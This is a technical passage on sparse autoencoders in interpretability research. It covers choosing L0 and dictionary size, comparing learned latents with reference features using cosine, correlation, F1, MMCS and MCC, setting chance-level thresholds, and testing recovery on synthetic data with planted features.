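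The agreement between the two measures is the best evidence that the problem extends beyond artificial data. But it comes from a few layers of two small models, and the curves are less tidy than those for planted features. In one layer of Gemma-2-2b, $c_{\text{dec}}$ is nearly flat over a wide range, so the measure is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one. There may also be no single best L0. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to have become cleaner while others had become more mixed, which suggests that L0 was too low for some latents and too high for others. JumpReLU autoencoders performed better at high L0, probably because each latent has its own threshold.

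Dictionary size has to be chosen first, because the right L0 depends on it. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained only 25 latents on the 50 planted features, the best L0 was about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most frequent features present in a sample. Some hedging remained even at that L0. For language models, the results on hedging are a reason to avoid dictionaries of a few thousand latents or fewer. Above that size, more latents reduce hedging but increase absorption and splitting. A Matryoshka loss with reduced weight on the inner levels is a reasonable choice for anyone who needs general and specific latents in the same dictionary. Chanin and colleagues tested no dictionary larger than 65,536 latents, so their measurements offer little guidance for dictionaries with millions of latents.

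With the size fixed, a practitioner can train several autoencoders over a wide range of L0, plot $c_{\text{dec}}$ against L0, and choose an L0 just above the point where $c_{\text{dec}}$ starts to climb. Labelled tasks, if available, can be used to check the choice. It is safer to choose an L0 that is too high than one that is too low, and any adjustment during training should lower L0, because the autoencoder that started too low recovered poorly. A low L0 does leave a person fewer latents to read for each token, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the very frequent latents became easier to interpret as sparsity increased. But it also brings more absorption, splitting and mixing, so it is a poor setting for comparing latents with known features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried adjusting L0 automatically during training, which worked very well on artificial data but needed a lot of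 tuning on language models.

Sweeps are expensive, and some warning signs are visible in a single autoencoder:

- The reconstructions are systematically shorter than the activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure this by finding the scaling factor that would minimise the error, and a need to scale up indicates shrinkage.
- Many latents are dead, so the dictionary is smaller in effect than on paper.
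- Some latents are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. A few are normal in JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders, but they deserve suspicion.
- A typical input has sizeable positive and negative components along many unrelated decoder directions. On Gemma-2-2b this spread was wide at L0 values of 10 and 2,000 and much narrower at 200.
- A latent with a clear general label is inactive on some obvious cases, while another latent is active on exactly those. This points to absorption.
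- A classifier for a simple property improves sharply when it may use two latents instead of one, which points to splitting.

A low reconstruction error does not rule out any of these problems except shrinkage.

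## Measuring similarity between a latent and a reference feature

A wrong dictionary can reconstruct activations well, so showing that it has recovered the reference features requires comparing its latents with them directly. A researcher can compare their directions, their activation strengths over many inputs, or just the inputs on which each is active. These comparisons often agree, but absorption makes them disagree.

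Take the animal and dog latents from the earlier example, and suppose that 1,000 inputs include 75 about cats, 25 about dogs and none about other animals:

| Latent | Reference feature | Cosine | Correlation | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | animal | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 2 | dog | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Because latent 1 is inactive on dogs, it misses a quarter of the animals. Someone comparing only directions would still accept latent 1 and doubt latent 2, while someone comparing only activity would do the reverse.

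### Cosine of directions

For a reference feature with direction $\mathbf{u}_i$ and a latent with decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_j$,

$$\cos(\mathbf{u}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)=\frac{\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j}{\lVert\mathbf{u}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_j\rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Computing it requires only the two vectors and no data, but the researcher has to know the reference direction. This direction is easy to get for planted features and for features from other dictionaries for the same layer, but it is rarely known in a trained network. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) avoids this problem by using a transformer that activates only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in a layer at a time. Each neuron has a key, the input pattern that activates it, and a value, the vector it adds to the model's running activation. Both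 are weights of the network, so they can serve as references.

A latent has an encoder direction and a decoder direction, which can differ. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask compare decoder directions, following a suggestion by Neel Nanda. They reason that training shapes the encoder partly to avoid interference from other features, while the decoder determines what the latent adds downstream. *Sparse Transformer* compares the value vectors with both encoder and decoder directions.

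Some researchers use the absolute cosine, which counts opposite directions as a match. This is risky for latents, whose activations are never negative. In the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, four features shared two dimensions as two pairs of opposite directions. The absolute cosine would give a latent representing one feature in a pair a perfect score for the opposite feature too.

The cosine also depends on the form of the dictionary. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies decoder directions with only $d$ nonzero entries out of $m$. Such a direction has a cosine of at most $\sqrt{d/m}$ with a direction whose entries all have the same magnitude. With 50 nonzero entries out of 512, the maximum is 0.31, even if both directions represent the same feature. The paper therefore also compares the inputs on which latents are active.

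### Correlation of activations

If $a_i(t)$ is the strength of the reference feature on input $t$, and $f_j(t)$ is the activity of the latent, their correlation is

$$r_{ij}=\frac{\sum_t \big(a_i(t)-\bar a_i\big)\big(f_j(t)-\bar f_j\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \big(a_i(t)-\bar a_i\big)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t \big(f_j(t)-\bar f_j\big)^2}}$$

where a bar marks an average over inputs. This needs a measured strength for the reference on every input, but no direction. It therefore works between models whose layers have different widths, where a cosine has no meaning. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used it to pair latents from a model with 512 dimensions with latents from one with 768. They compared only models that divide text into the same tokens, because the calculation needs both activities for each token.

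Correlation captures only straight-line relationships. *Continual Learning of Nonlinear Independent Representations* (2024) gives the example of a variable and its square, whose correlation can be 0 even though the variable determines its square. This happens when the variable is symmetric around zero. For activation strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation is 0.97, so the problem is milder for latents. Where the problem matters, a researcher can correlate ranks instead of values.

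A bigger problem is that features occur together. Suppose two features have equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, and a latent simply adds them up. The latent's correlation with either feature is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

This correlation is 0.71 for uncorrelated features but 0.97 at $\rho = 0.9$, although the latent is an equal mixture in both cases. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Who Guards the Guardians?* that a score built from activation correlations approaches 1 as the correlation between the true features approaches 1, even if every learned unit mixes several features. The cosine does not have this weakness. If two features have orthogonal directions, a latent halfway between them has a cosine of 0.71 with each, however often the features occur together.

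In ordinary dictionaries, the two measures seem to agree fairly well. Bussmann and Leask found a high correlation between decoder cosine and a measure of shared activity for similar latents, and chose the cosine because it takes much less compute.

### Precision, recall and F1 of firing

Often the reference is only a yes-or-no label. A researcher can then treat the latent as a classifier and count the inputs on which both are active (TP), only the latent is active (FP) and only the reference is present (FN):

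$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Precision is the share of the latent's firings that occur where the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. F1 combines them and is high only if both are. The Jaccard index, $TP/(TP+FP+FN)$, ranks latents in the same order as F1 but gives lower numbers. Latent 1 in the opening example has a Jaccard index of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.86.

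These counts ignore how strongly a latent is active, so precision and recall depend on the cutoff for calling it active. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat any activity above zero as active. Under that rule, a latent that is barely active on thousands of irrelevant inputs has low precision even if it is strongly active only on relevant ones. The Arabic-script latent is a mild case of this. A higher cutoff would have raised its precision but lowered its recall.

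F1 also depends on how common the feature is. A latent that is always active has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the feature's frequency. This useless latent scores 0.67 if the feature is present on half the inputs and 0.02 if it is present on 1% of them.

### Mean max cosine similarity

All these measures apply to one latent and one feature. To score a whole dictionary, a researcher also has to decide which latent goes with which feature, since the order of the latents is arbitrary. The simplest rule is to give each reference feature its nearest latent and average the results. With $N$ reference features,

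$$\mathrm{MMCS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\cos(\mathbf{u}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)$$

Conjecture used this mean max cosine similarity in its 2022 report, and the measure is still common. Latents that are not the nearest match to any reference feature are left out of the average, so the measure still works when a dictionary has more latents than there are features.

The following cosines show how it works, and where it can mislead:

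| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference A | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Reference B | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Reference C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.97 |

The largest values in the three rows are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.97, so MMCS is 0.94. This is close to the score for complete recovery, even though latent 1 is the best match for both A and B and no latent in the dictionary distinguishes them.

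The average can also run over latents instead of reference features. The largest values in the columns are 0.95, 0.40 and 0.97, with a mean of 0.77. The average over references measures how close the features are to their nearest latents, much like recall, while the average over latents measures how close the latents are to their nearest features, much like precision. Adding 97 random latents to this dictionary could not lower the average over references, but it would probably bring the average over latents close to the level of chance.

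Papers do not always average over the same set. *Group-SAE* (2024) compares two sets of autoencoders and states that it averages over the latents of the baseline set. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) finds the nearest feature for each latent, then reports the share of features with at least one latent above a threshold. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) applies MMCS to a single dictionary by comparing each latent with its nearest neighbour. A high value there suggests that features have split into several similar latents, so one might prefer this version of MMCS to be low.

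Best-match scores can mislead when sizes differ, because a large enough dictionary will score as similar to almost anything. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) illustrates the problem with two hypothetical networks of three units each, which score 0 against each other, and a third network that contains copies of all six units. Each small network scores 1 against the large one.

### One-to-one matching and MCC

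A stricter rule allows each latent to match only one feature and each feature only one latent. The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, is the average over the best set of pairs. In the form that Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, apply to dictionaries,

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{1}{\min(N,M)}\;\max_{\text{matchings}}\sum_{(i,j)}\big|\cos(\mathbf{u}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)\big|$$

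where $M$ is the number of latents. They use it both against planted features and between two training runs.

Three features and three latents allow six matchings, which a person can check by hand. For 3,200 of each, the number of matchings has nearly 10,000 digits. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. It starts by turning each cosine into a cost, one minus the cosine:

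| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference A | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Reference B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Reference C | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.03 |

The algorithm then subtracts the smallest cost in each row from that whole row. Every complete matching uses exactly one entry per row, so this lowers the total of every matching by the same amount and cannot change which is best. It does the same for each column:

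| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference A | 0 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Reference B | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Reference C | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0 |

No cost is negative, so a matching made entirely of zeros has the lowest possible total cost. If the zeros do not yet allow a complete matching, the algorithm keeps adjusting the values in rows and columns until they do. Here the diagonal is a complete matching of zeros. Its cosines are 0.95, 0.40 and 0.97, which gives an MCC of 0.77. Latent 1 can no longer be matched to both A and B, so B is matched to latent 2, which is less similar to it.

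Simpler rules can miss the best matching. *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery* (2016) pairs directions greedily, taking the highest remaining value each time. Suppose feature A has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with two latents, and feature B has cosines of 0.8 and 0.1 with the same two. The greedy rule pairs A with the first latent and B with the second, for a mean of 0.5. The best matching pairs A with the second and B with the first, for a mean of 0.8.

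MCC comes from independent component analysis, where researchers usually compute it from activations. *ICE-BeeM* (2020), for example, correlates the true and learned values over the data and then finds the best pairing. Work on sparse autoencoders mostly uses cosines of decoder directions instead, but the result is still called MCC. The two versions can give different results for the same dictionary, for the same reasons that cosine and correlation can differ. *I Don't Need u* (2021) reports MCC both directly and after fitting a linear map from one set of units to the other. The second score is weaker because it can be high even if no unit in one set corresponds to any single unit in the other.

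One-to-one matching fixes the double counting in MMCS, but features left without a latent do not lower the score, because the formula divides by the smaller of the two sizes. Joshi and colleagues tested an encoder that kept only one of ten features, and it scored 1.0. *SynthSAEBench* recommends training 4,096 latents on 16,384 planted features, so an MCC of 1 would be possible there with three quarters of the features missing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also report uniqueness, which is the number of different features that are the best match for at least one latent, divided by the number of latents. Uniqueness sets no minimum quality for a match, so it is 1.0 in the worked example even though latent 2 matches B at a cosine of only 0.40.

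MCC can also be too low. Joshi and colleagues tested encoders that spread each feature over several units, such as the sine and cosine of its value. The units together determined the feature completely, but MCC was about 0.85 with two units per feature and 0.65 with ten. Splitting a feature into several latents in a large dictionary would presumably also lower MCC.

Sometimes the problem is with the list of reference features. Joshi and colleagues describe a circuit with four measurable quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current together determine voltage, so temperature and current are enough to work out the other two. Whether a representation with only temperature and current is complete depends on the level of description the researcher wanted.

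Khosla and Williams propose soft matching as a compromise for sets of different sizes. Within each set, all units have the same total weight, and a unit may divide its weight among several partners in the other set. When the sets are the same size, the result is the same as one-to-one matching. In their example of two small networks and a large one, each small network scores 0.5 against the large one because half of the large network has no counterpart. This is sensible for comparing two networks but may be too strict for measuring recovery, because it lowers the score of a dictionary that contains every reference feature along with many others.

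### Chance level

With enough latents, some will lie near any given direction by accident. Let $c_1,\dots,c_M$ be the cosines between a fixed reference direction and $M$ random directions in $n$ dimensions. Each is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size, and for any positive $s$ it satisfies $\mathbb{E}[e^{s c_j}]\le e^{s^2/2n}$. The exponential of the largest cosine cannot exceed the sum of all the exponentials, so

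$$e^{\,s\,\mathbb{E}[\max_j c_j]}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,s\max_j c_j}\big]\;\le\; M e^{s^2/2n}$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $s$ gives a bound of $\ln M/s + s/2n$, which is smallest at $s=\sqrt{2n\ln M}$. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j c_j\big]\le\sqrt{\frac{2\ln M}{n}}$$

For the 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions that Korznikov and colleagues trained, the bound is 0.40 and the actual average is about 0.35, so an MMCS of 0.35 on their data would not be evidence of learning. With absolute cosines, $2M$ replaces $M$ and the bound rises to 0.42.

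The number of dimensions matters much more than the number of latents, which enters only through its logarithm:

| Dimensions $n$ | Latents $M$ | Upper bound on the chance level |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3,200 | 0.40 |
| 768 | 4,096 | 0.15 |
| 4,096 | 131,072 | 0.08 |

*SynthSAEBench* offers a rough check on the formula. It plants 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions and adjusts them slightly to push them apart. After this adjustment, each direction's largest absolute cosine with any other is about 0.15 on average, compared with the formula's bound of 0.16.

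The bottom row has the dimensions of a dictionary for Llama 3 8B, but 0.08 is probably too low for a real model. The formula assumes that random directions spread evenly through the space, whereas activations vary far more along some directions than others. If the directions in that dictionary effectively occupied only 100 dimensions, the bound would be 0.49. A better null baseline draws random directions with the same covariance as the activations, as Korznikov and colleagues do for some of their random dictionaries.

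Correlations also have a chance level, with the number of inputs in place of $n$. The activity of a latent over $T$ inputs is a vector with $T$ entries, and a correlation is the cosine of two such vectors after subtracting their means. Joshi and colleagues accordingly find that the MCC of pure noise grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln M/T}$, which is 0.24 for 4,096 units and 300 inputs. In one of their tests, noise scored 0.83 with half as many units as inputs. They consider MCC unreliable unless there are more than about ten inputs per unit, which for 4,096 units means over 40,000 inputs.

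Rare latents need even more care, because this approximation assumes that activity is spread over many inputs. If a feature is present on only one input in a sample of 1,000, and a latent happens to be active on that input alone, their correlation is exactly 1.

### Thresholds

A researcher has to choose the minimum cosine that counts as a match before reporting what share of features an autoencoder recovered. Korznikov and colleagues use 0.8. Bussmann and Leask use 0.7 to decide whether a latent in a larger dictionary has a counterpart in a smaller one, and describe the choice as somewhat arbitrary. They chose it partly because adding a latent from the larger dictionary to the smaller one mostly reduced the reconstruction error when the cosine was below about 0.7, and mostly increased it when the cosine was higher. They also chose it because it is close to the cosine of 45 degrees, the angle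 beyond which two directions are closer to perpendicular than to parallel.

The table compares these thresholds with two stricter ones, 0.9 and 0.95. Its last two columns give the share of reference features that would find a match among random latents, counting either sign:

| Threshold | Angle | Squared length outside the reference direction | Chance matches, 16 latents in 8 dimensions | Chance matches, 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions |
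|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 46° | 51% | 44% | almost none |
| 0.8 | 37° | 36% | 14% | almost none |
| 0.9 | 26° | 19% | 1.5% | almost none |
| 0.95 | 18° | 10% | 0.1% | almost none |

A similarity threshold of 0.8 is very strict in 100 dimensions but weak in 8. Song and colleagues planted 16 features in 8 dimensions, where random latents would have an average similarity of 0.68 if each feature were matched to its nearest latent. Their ordinary autoencoder's MCC of 0.63 is close to that, though one-to-one matching makes the chance level somewhat lower.

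In a large space, chance matches are no longer a concern at any of these thresholds, so the choice depends on how much impurity a match may contain. At a cosine of 0.8, more than a third of the latent's squared length comes from directions other than the reference feature's. Two latents can each have a cosine of 0.8 with the same feature and only 0.28 with each other, whereas if each has 0.95 with the feature, they must have at least 0.8 with each other. The dog latent, at 0.71, would pass Bussmann and Leask's threshold and fail the others. Catching mixtures of two features therefore requires a threshold well above 0.71.

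### Comparing whole representations

Other measures compare two sets of units as a whole, without matching individual units. Researchers developed them for comparing layers or brain areas, where nobody knows which units correspond. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activity of the two sets, with one row per input, one column per unit, and each column's mean subtracted.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between every pair of inputs within $X$, does the same within $Y$, and correlates the two lists of distances. It gives a high score if inputs that are close together in one representation are also close together in the other.

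Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the same kind of structure with dot products instead of distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give its linear form as

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, calls it one of the most widely used measures for comparing neural representations.

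Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of the units in $X$ and the weighted sum of the units in $Y$ that correlate most strongly. It then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations.

None of these scores changes when one representation is rotated. Consider two reference features that are each present on half the inputs, independently of each other, and two learned units that contain the same information turned by 45 degrees. A constant keeps the second unit from going negative:

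| Input | Feature A | Feature B | Unit 1: (A + B)/√2 | Unit 2: (B − A)/√2 + 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

In both representations, the distance between "neither" and "A only" is 1 and the distance between "neither" and "both" is 1.41. All the other distances match too, so RSA gives 1. After subtracting the means, $X^{\top}X$ and $Y^{\top}Y$ both equal the identity matrix, and $Y^{\top}X$ is a rotation matrix whose squared entries sum to 2. CKA is therefore 2/(√2 × √2) = 1. CCA also gives 1, because weighted sums of the units reproduce A and B exactly. Yet each unit's correlation with each feature is 0.71 in absolute value, because unit 1 responds to both features and unit 2 responds to the difference between them.

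With more than two dimensions, a rotation can lower the correlations further. After a random rotation of 100 uncorrelated features, the best correlation between a feature and any single unit would average at most 0.33, but all three scores would still be 1. Khosla and Williams show the effect of rotation on the 64 filters in the first layer of AlexNet, an image classifier. Many of the original filters detect edges, but almost none visibly do after a random rotation. CKA and CCA still treat the two sets as equivalent.

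Kornblith and colleagues regard this insensitivity as an advantage, because rotating a layer preserves every distance between inputs and, under some conditions, has no effect on how a network trains. Khosla and Williams reply that functions such as ReLU act on each unit separately, which gives the individual axes a special role. They also find that networks trained from different starting points line up better along their original axes than after a random rotation. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary is meant to find particular directions, so a measure that gives the same score after any rotation cannot show whether the dictionary found them.

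Another limitation of CCA is that stretching a representation, like rotating it, leaves the score unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure with this property gives the same score to all representations with at least as many independent units as there are inputs. A CCA score for 16,384 latents on 1,000 inputs may therefore be uninformative. SVCCA, a common variant, reduces this problem by first discarding the directions with little variance.

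These measures are useful once a researcher has paired the latents in some other way. Lan and colleagues paired latents across two language models by their activation correlation. They then applied RSA and SVCCA to the decoder directions, with paired latents in place of inputs, and compared the scores with those from random pairings. This tests whether latents are arranged similarly in the two dictionaries, for instance whether "king" lies about as far from "queen" in both. Lan and colleagues say they are not measuring whether either dictionary captures the true features. Their scores rose significantly when they dropped pairs whose strongest activity was on punctuation, spaces and similar tokens.

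### What to report

Someone who reads that an autoencoder recovered most of a set of features can only judge the claim if the report states:

- **The measure.** For cosines, this includes whether they use the encoder or the decoder and whether opposite directions count. For F1, it includes how active a latent has to be.
- **The matching rule.** A best-match score should say which side it averages over. A one-to-one score should say how many features had no partner.
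- **The threshold.** Recovery at several thresholds is better than at one, since the choice is partly arbitrary.
- **The chance level.** This requires the number of dimensions and latents, or the number of inputs for activation measures, and preferably the score of a random dictionary under the same rule.
- **The result for each feature.** Its frequency belongs beside it, along with how often the matching latent is active, because a latent with the right direction may never fire.

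The same mean can come from very different outcomes. Suppose two autoencoders each have an MMCS of 0.94 on 100 planted features. The first has a cosine of 0.94 for every feature, and the second has a cosine of 1 for 94 features and 0 for the other six. The first recovers all 100 features at a threshold of 0.9 but none at 0.95, while the second recovers 94 at either threshold.

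## Testing recovery on data with planted features

Only planted features give researchers a complete set of reference directions to test recovery against. An early test in 2022 went very well, but larger tests in 2026 went much worse and gave conflicting results about which training objective is best.

### From random directions to a recovery score

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Draw the feature directions, usually at random from all vectors of length 1.
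2. For each sample, decide which features are present.
3. Draw a strength for each present feature, multiply it by the feature's direction, and add up the results. The sum is one artificial activation.
4. Train a sparse autoencoder on many such activations, without showing it the directions or strengths.
5. Match the decoder directions to the planted ones and score the result.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a small version of this test, with 100 random directions in 50 dimensions. Each sample contains exactly five features, each with a strength of at least 0.5. The autoencoder has 100 latents and keeps the five strongest, so its size and sparsity match the data.

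The difficulty of such a test depends partly on how much the features interfere. Random directions in $n$ dimensions overlap by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, with either sign. If $k$ features of similar strength are present, their overlaps with an absent feature partly cancel and typically add up to $\sqrt{k/n}$ times the strength of one feature. With five features present in 50 dimensions, this is about 0.32, so an absent feature often appears about a third as strong as a present one.

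### The 2022 toy study

In Conjecture's 2022 report, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge planted 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five present in each sample. Interference was only about 0.14. An autoencoder with 512 latents and a suitable L1 penalty recovered nearly all the features. This slightly surprised them, because they had thought the autoencoder might reconstruct the data well while learning the wrong directions, as it did when the penalty was too weak.

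The penalty had to be between about 0.03 and 0.3. Dictionaries with up to eight times as many latents as features also recovered almost every feature, but they needed a stronger penalty. This was partly because the loss averaged activity over the whole dictionary instead of summing it, so doubling the number of latents halved the penalty on each active one. One author later regretted averaging because it made good settings harder to find.

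The test was easy in several ways. It had only two features per dimension, whereas dictionaries for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension. The features were also at most weakly correlated, because the procedure correlated their probabilities of being present but then drew each feature separately.

Conjecture acknowledged most of these limits because a small language model gave different results. In the planted data, dead latents appeared once the dictionary was too large, which seemed a useful sign of when to stop adding latents. In the language model, none appeared even at 102,400 latents. Conjecture suggested several possible reasons for the difference. The planted data had low superposition and simple statistics, the autoencoders might have been undertrained, the activations might have been noisy, and a feature in a language model might be a spread of directions rather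 than a single one.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues used much heavier superposition, with 32 features per dimension. To help the autoencoders, they set the dictionary size to 3,200 and L0 to 20, matching the data. In one version of the data, each feature appeared in 0.625% of samples. In the other, frequencies ranged from about 6% down to one sample in 300,000, because features in language models seem to vary widely in frequency. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

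| Design | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 features | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

These failures had little effect on reconstruction. The three designs that recovered almost nothing at equal frequencies still had an explained variance of about 0.67. At unequal frequencies, all four designs reached about 0.71. This is possible because there are 3,200 directions in a space of only 100 dimensions, and more than 10<sup>51</sup> ways to choose 20 of them. Many different dictionaries therefore contain a combination fairly close to a given activation.

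The success of TopK is harder to explain. Korznikov and colleagues attribute it to the strict limit on every sample, which makes alternatives harder to find during training. BatchTopK applies the limit only on average, but it recovered every planted feature in the small orthogonal examples of *Sparse but Wrong*, so its failure here must also depend on the data. Korznikov and colleagues did not isolate the cause and regard TopK's advantage as an artefact of their simple setup, because it disappeared on real activations.

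The 99.9% also describes only the dictionary's directions, and latents can be poor detectors even when those directions are almost perfect. Interference in this data is about 0.45, and at any moment about 3,180 absent features could produce a false signal. A rough calculation suggests that if a TopK autoencoder had exactly the right directions in both its encoder and its decoder, only about seven of the 20 latents it selected would correspond to features that were present.

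When features occurred at unequal frequencies, all four designs mainly recovered the most common ones. Matryoshka recovered somewhat more features of middling frequency but missed some of the most frequent. Counting every feature equally understates how much of the data the recovered features cover, because the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most frequent 43% for nearly 99%. If the recovered features were exactly the most common ones, TopK would miss very little of what appears in a typical sample, while the other designs would miss almost half. For someone looking for a rare feature, the unweighted count is still the relevant one.

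### Correlation and hierarchy in SynthSAEBench

Korznikov and colleagues drew every feature independently, which is unlikely to be realistic. The 16,384 features of SynthSAEBench are correlated, and many also form hierarchies. For each sample, the generator draws a standard normal number for each feature and includes the feature if that number exceeds a threshold. A feature meant to appear in 1% of samples has a threshold of 2.33, which a standard normal number exceeds 1% of the time. The generator correlates the numbers across features, so some features tend to appear together while each keeps its own frequency.

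The 128 trees contain 10,880 of the features. Each tree has one root and three further levels, with four children per parent. The generator removes a child if its parent is absent, and keeps at most one child of each parent, just as an animal cannot be both a dog and a bird. These rules make children rarer, so the generator first draws them more often to compensate. For example, if a child should appear in 1% of samples and its parent appears in 10%, the generator starts with a 10% chance of drawing the child, then raises it to make up for the times a sibling is kept instead. A child is also stronger when its parent is stronger.

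A sample contains an average of 34 features in 768 dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs with 4,096 latents each, at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds per value. They compared directions using MCC. They also treated each latent as a detector for the feature nearest its decoder direction and averaged the F1 scores over latents.

Matryoshka autoencoders had the highest MCC and F1 (about 0.88 at its peak), even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. The hierarchy probably explains much of this. Absorption lowers recall for general latents and MCC for specific ones, and *Learning Multilevel Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* presents nested reconstructions as a remedy for absorption.

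The nesting that makes Matryoshka's latents match well also makes its reconstruction worse. Its general latents have to work in four reconstructions, which use the first 128 latents, the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096. They therefore cannot adapt entirely to the full dictionary, and the design gains less efficiency from mixing features than other designs do.

The benchmark may favour Matryoshka slightly. The benchmark has 128 trees and the innermost level of the autoencoder has 128 latents, so one general latent is available for each root. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also gave the dead latents at each level their own auxiliary loss, which improved the results. Matryoshka generally stayed ahead when they changed the correlations, the feature frequencies and the depth of the trees, although the version with deeper trees also had 128 roots. But when they made feature strengths vary widely,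 the ordinary L1 autoencoder had the best MCC, for reasons they could not explain.

Results from language models make it less likely that the ranking is a quirk of the benchmark. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues found in *SAEBench* that Matryoshka autoencoders did slightly worse than other designs on the usual proxy measures but much better at separating concepts. This advantage grew with dictionary size.

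Even Matryoshka did much worse than logistic regression trained with labels on the same activations, which reached an average F1 of 0.974 for the 4,096 most frequent features. The activations therefore contain information that can be extracted with a weighted sum but that the autoencoders miss. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the classifiers had labels and a separately tuned threshold for each feature. The autoencoders also had only one latent for every four features, which encourages hedging. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they expect dictionaries for language models to be too small as well.

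Raising L0 increased recall and reduced precision, so no setting was best for both. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites further work by Chanin in which the best L0 for matching directions differed from the best one for matching activity. Stronger correlations between features raised explained variance for most designs but slightly lowered F1, as would be expected if the autoencoders were mixing features that often occur together.

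### Matching pursuit

The best reconstructions on SynthSAEBench came from matching pursuit, a design that did poorly at matching features. Matching pursuit is a signal-processing algorithm from 1993, which *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) adapted into a sparse autoencoder. An ordinary encoder computes every latent's signal at once. Matching pursuit selects latents one at a time, starting with a remainder $\mathbf{r}$ equal to the whole activation. At each step it finds the decoder direction $\mathbf{d}$ with the largest dot product with the remainder, then subtracts that direction's contribution:

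$$\mathbf{r}_{\text{new}}=\mathbf{r}-(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{r})\,\mathbf{d}$$

The encoder repeats this step $k$ times. After each step, the remainder is orthogonal to the direction just used, so the next latent has to account for something else. *From Flat to Hierarchical* argues that this suits hierarchies in which parents and children have nearly orthogonal directions but siblings overlap. Once the encoder has removed "animal", it can search the remainder for "dog".

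The weakness shows up even with a perfect dictionary. Suppose the planted features are A = (1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (0, 1), and a sample contains A and C at strength 1. The activation is (1, 1), and matching pursuit takes two steps:

| Step | Remainder | Dot product with A | With B | With C | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.4 | 1 | B |
| 2 | (−0.12, 0.16) | −0.12 | 0 | 0.16 | C |

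The final remainder is (−0.12, 0), so the squared error is 0.014, less than 1% of the activation's squared length. Yet the encoder missed A, selected B although it was absent, and gave C a strength of 0.16 instead of 1. If a one-step encoder selected B and C at their original signals of 1.4 and 1, its squared error would be 0.72, and training to reduce that error would discourage the mistake. Matching pursuit can correct for the mistake at the next step, which leaves little error for training to reduce.

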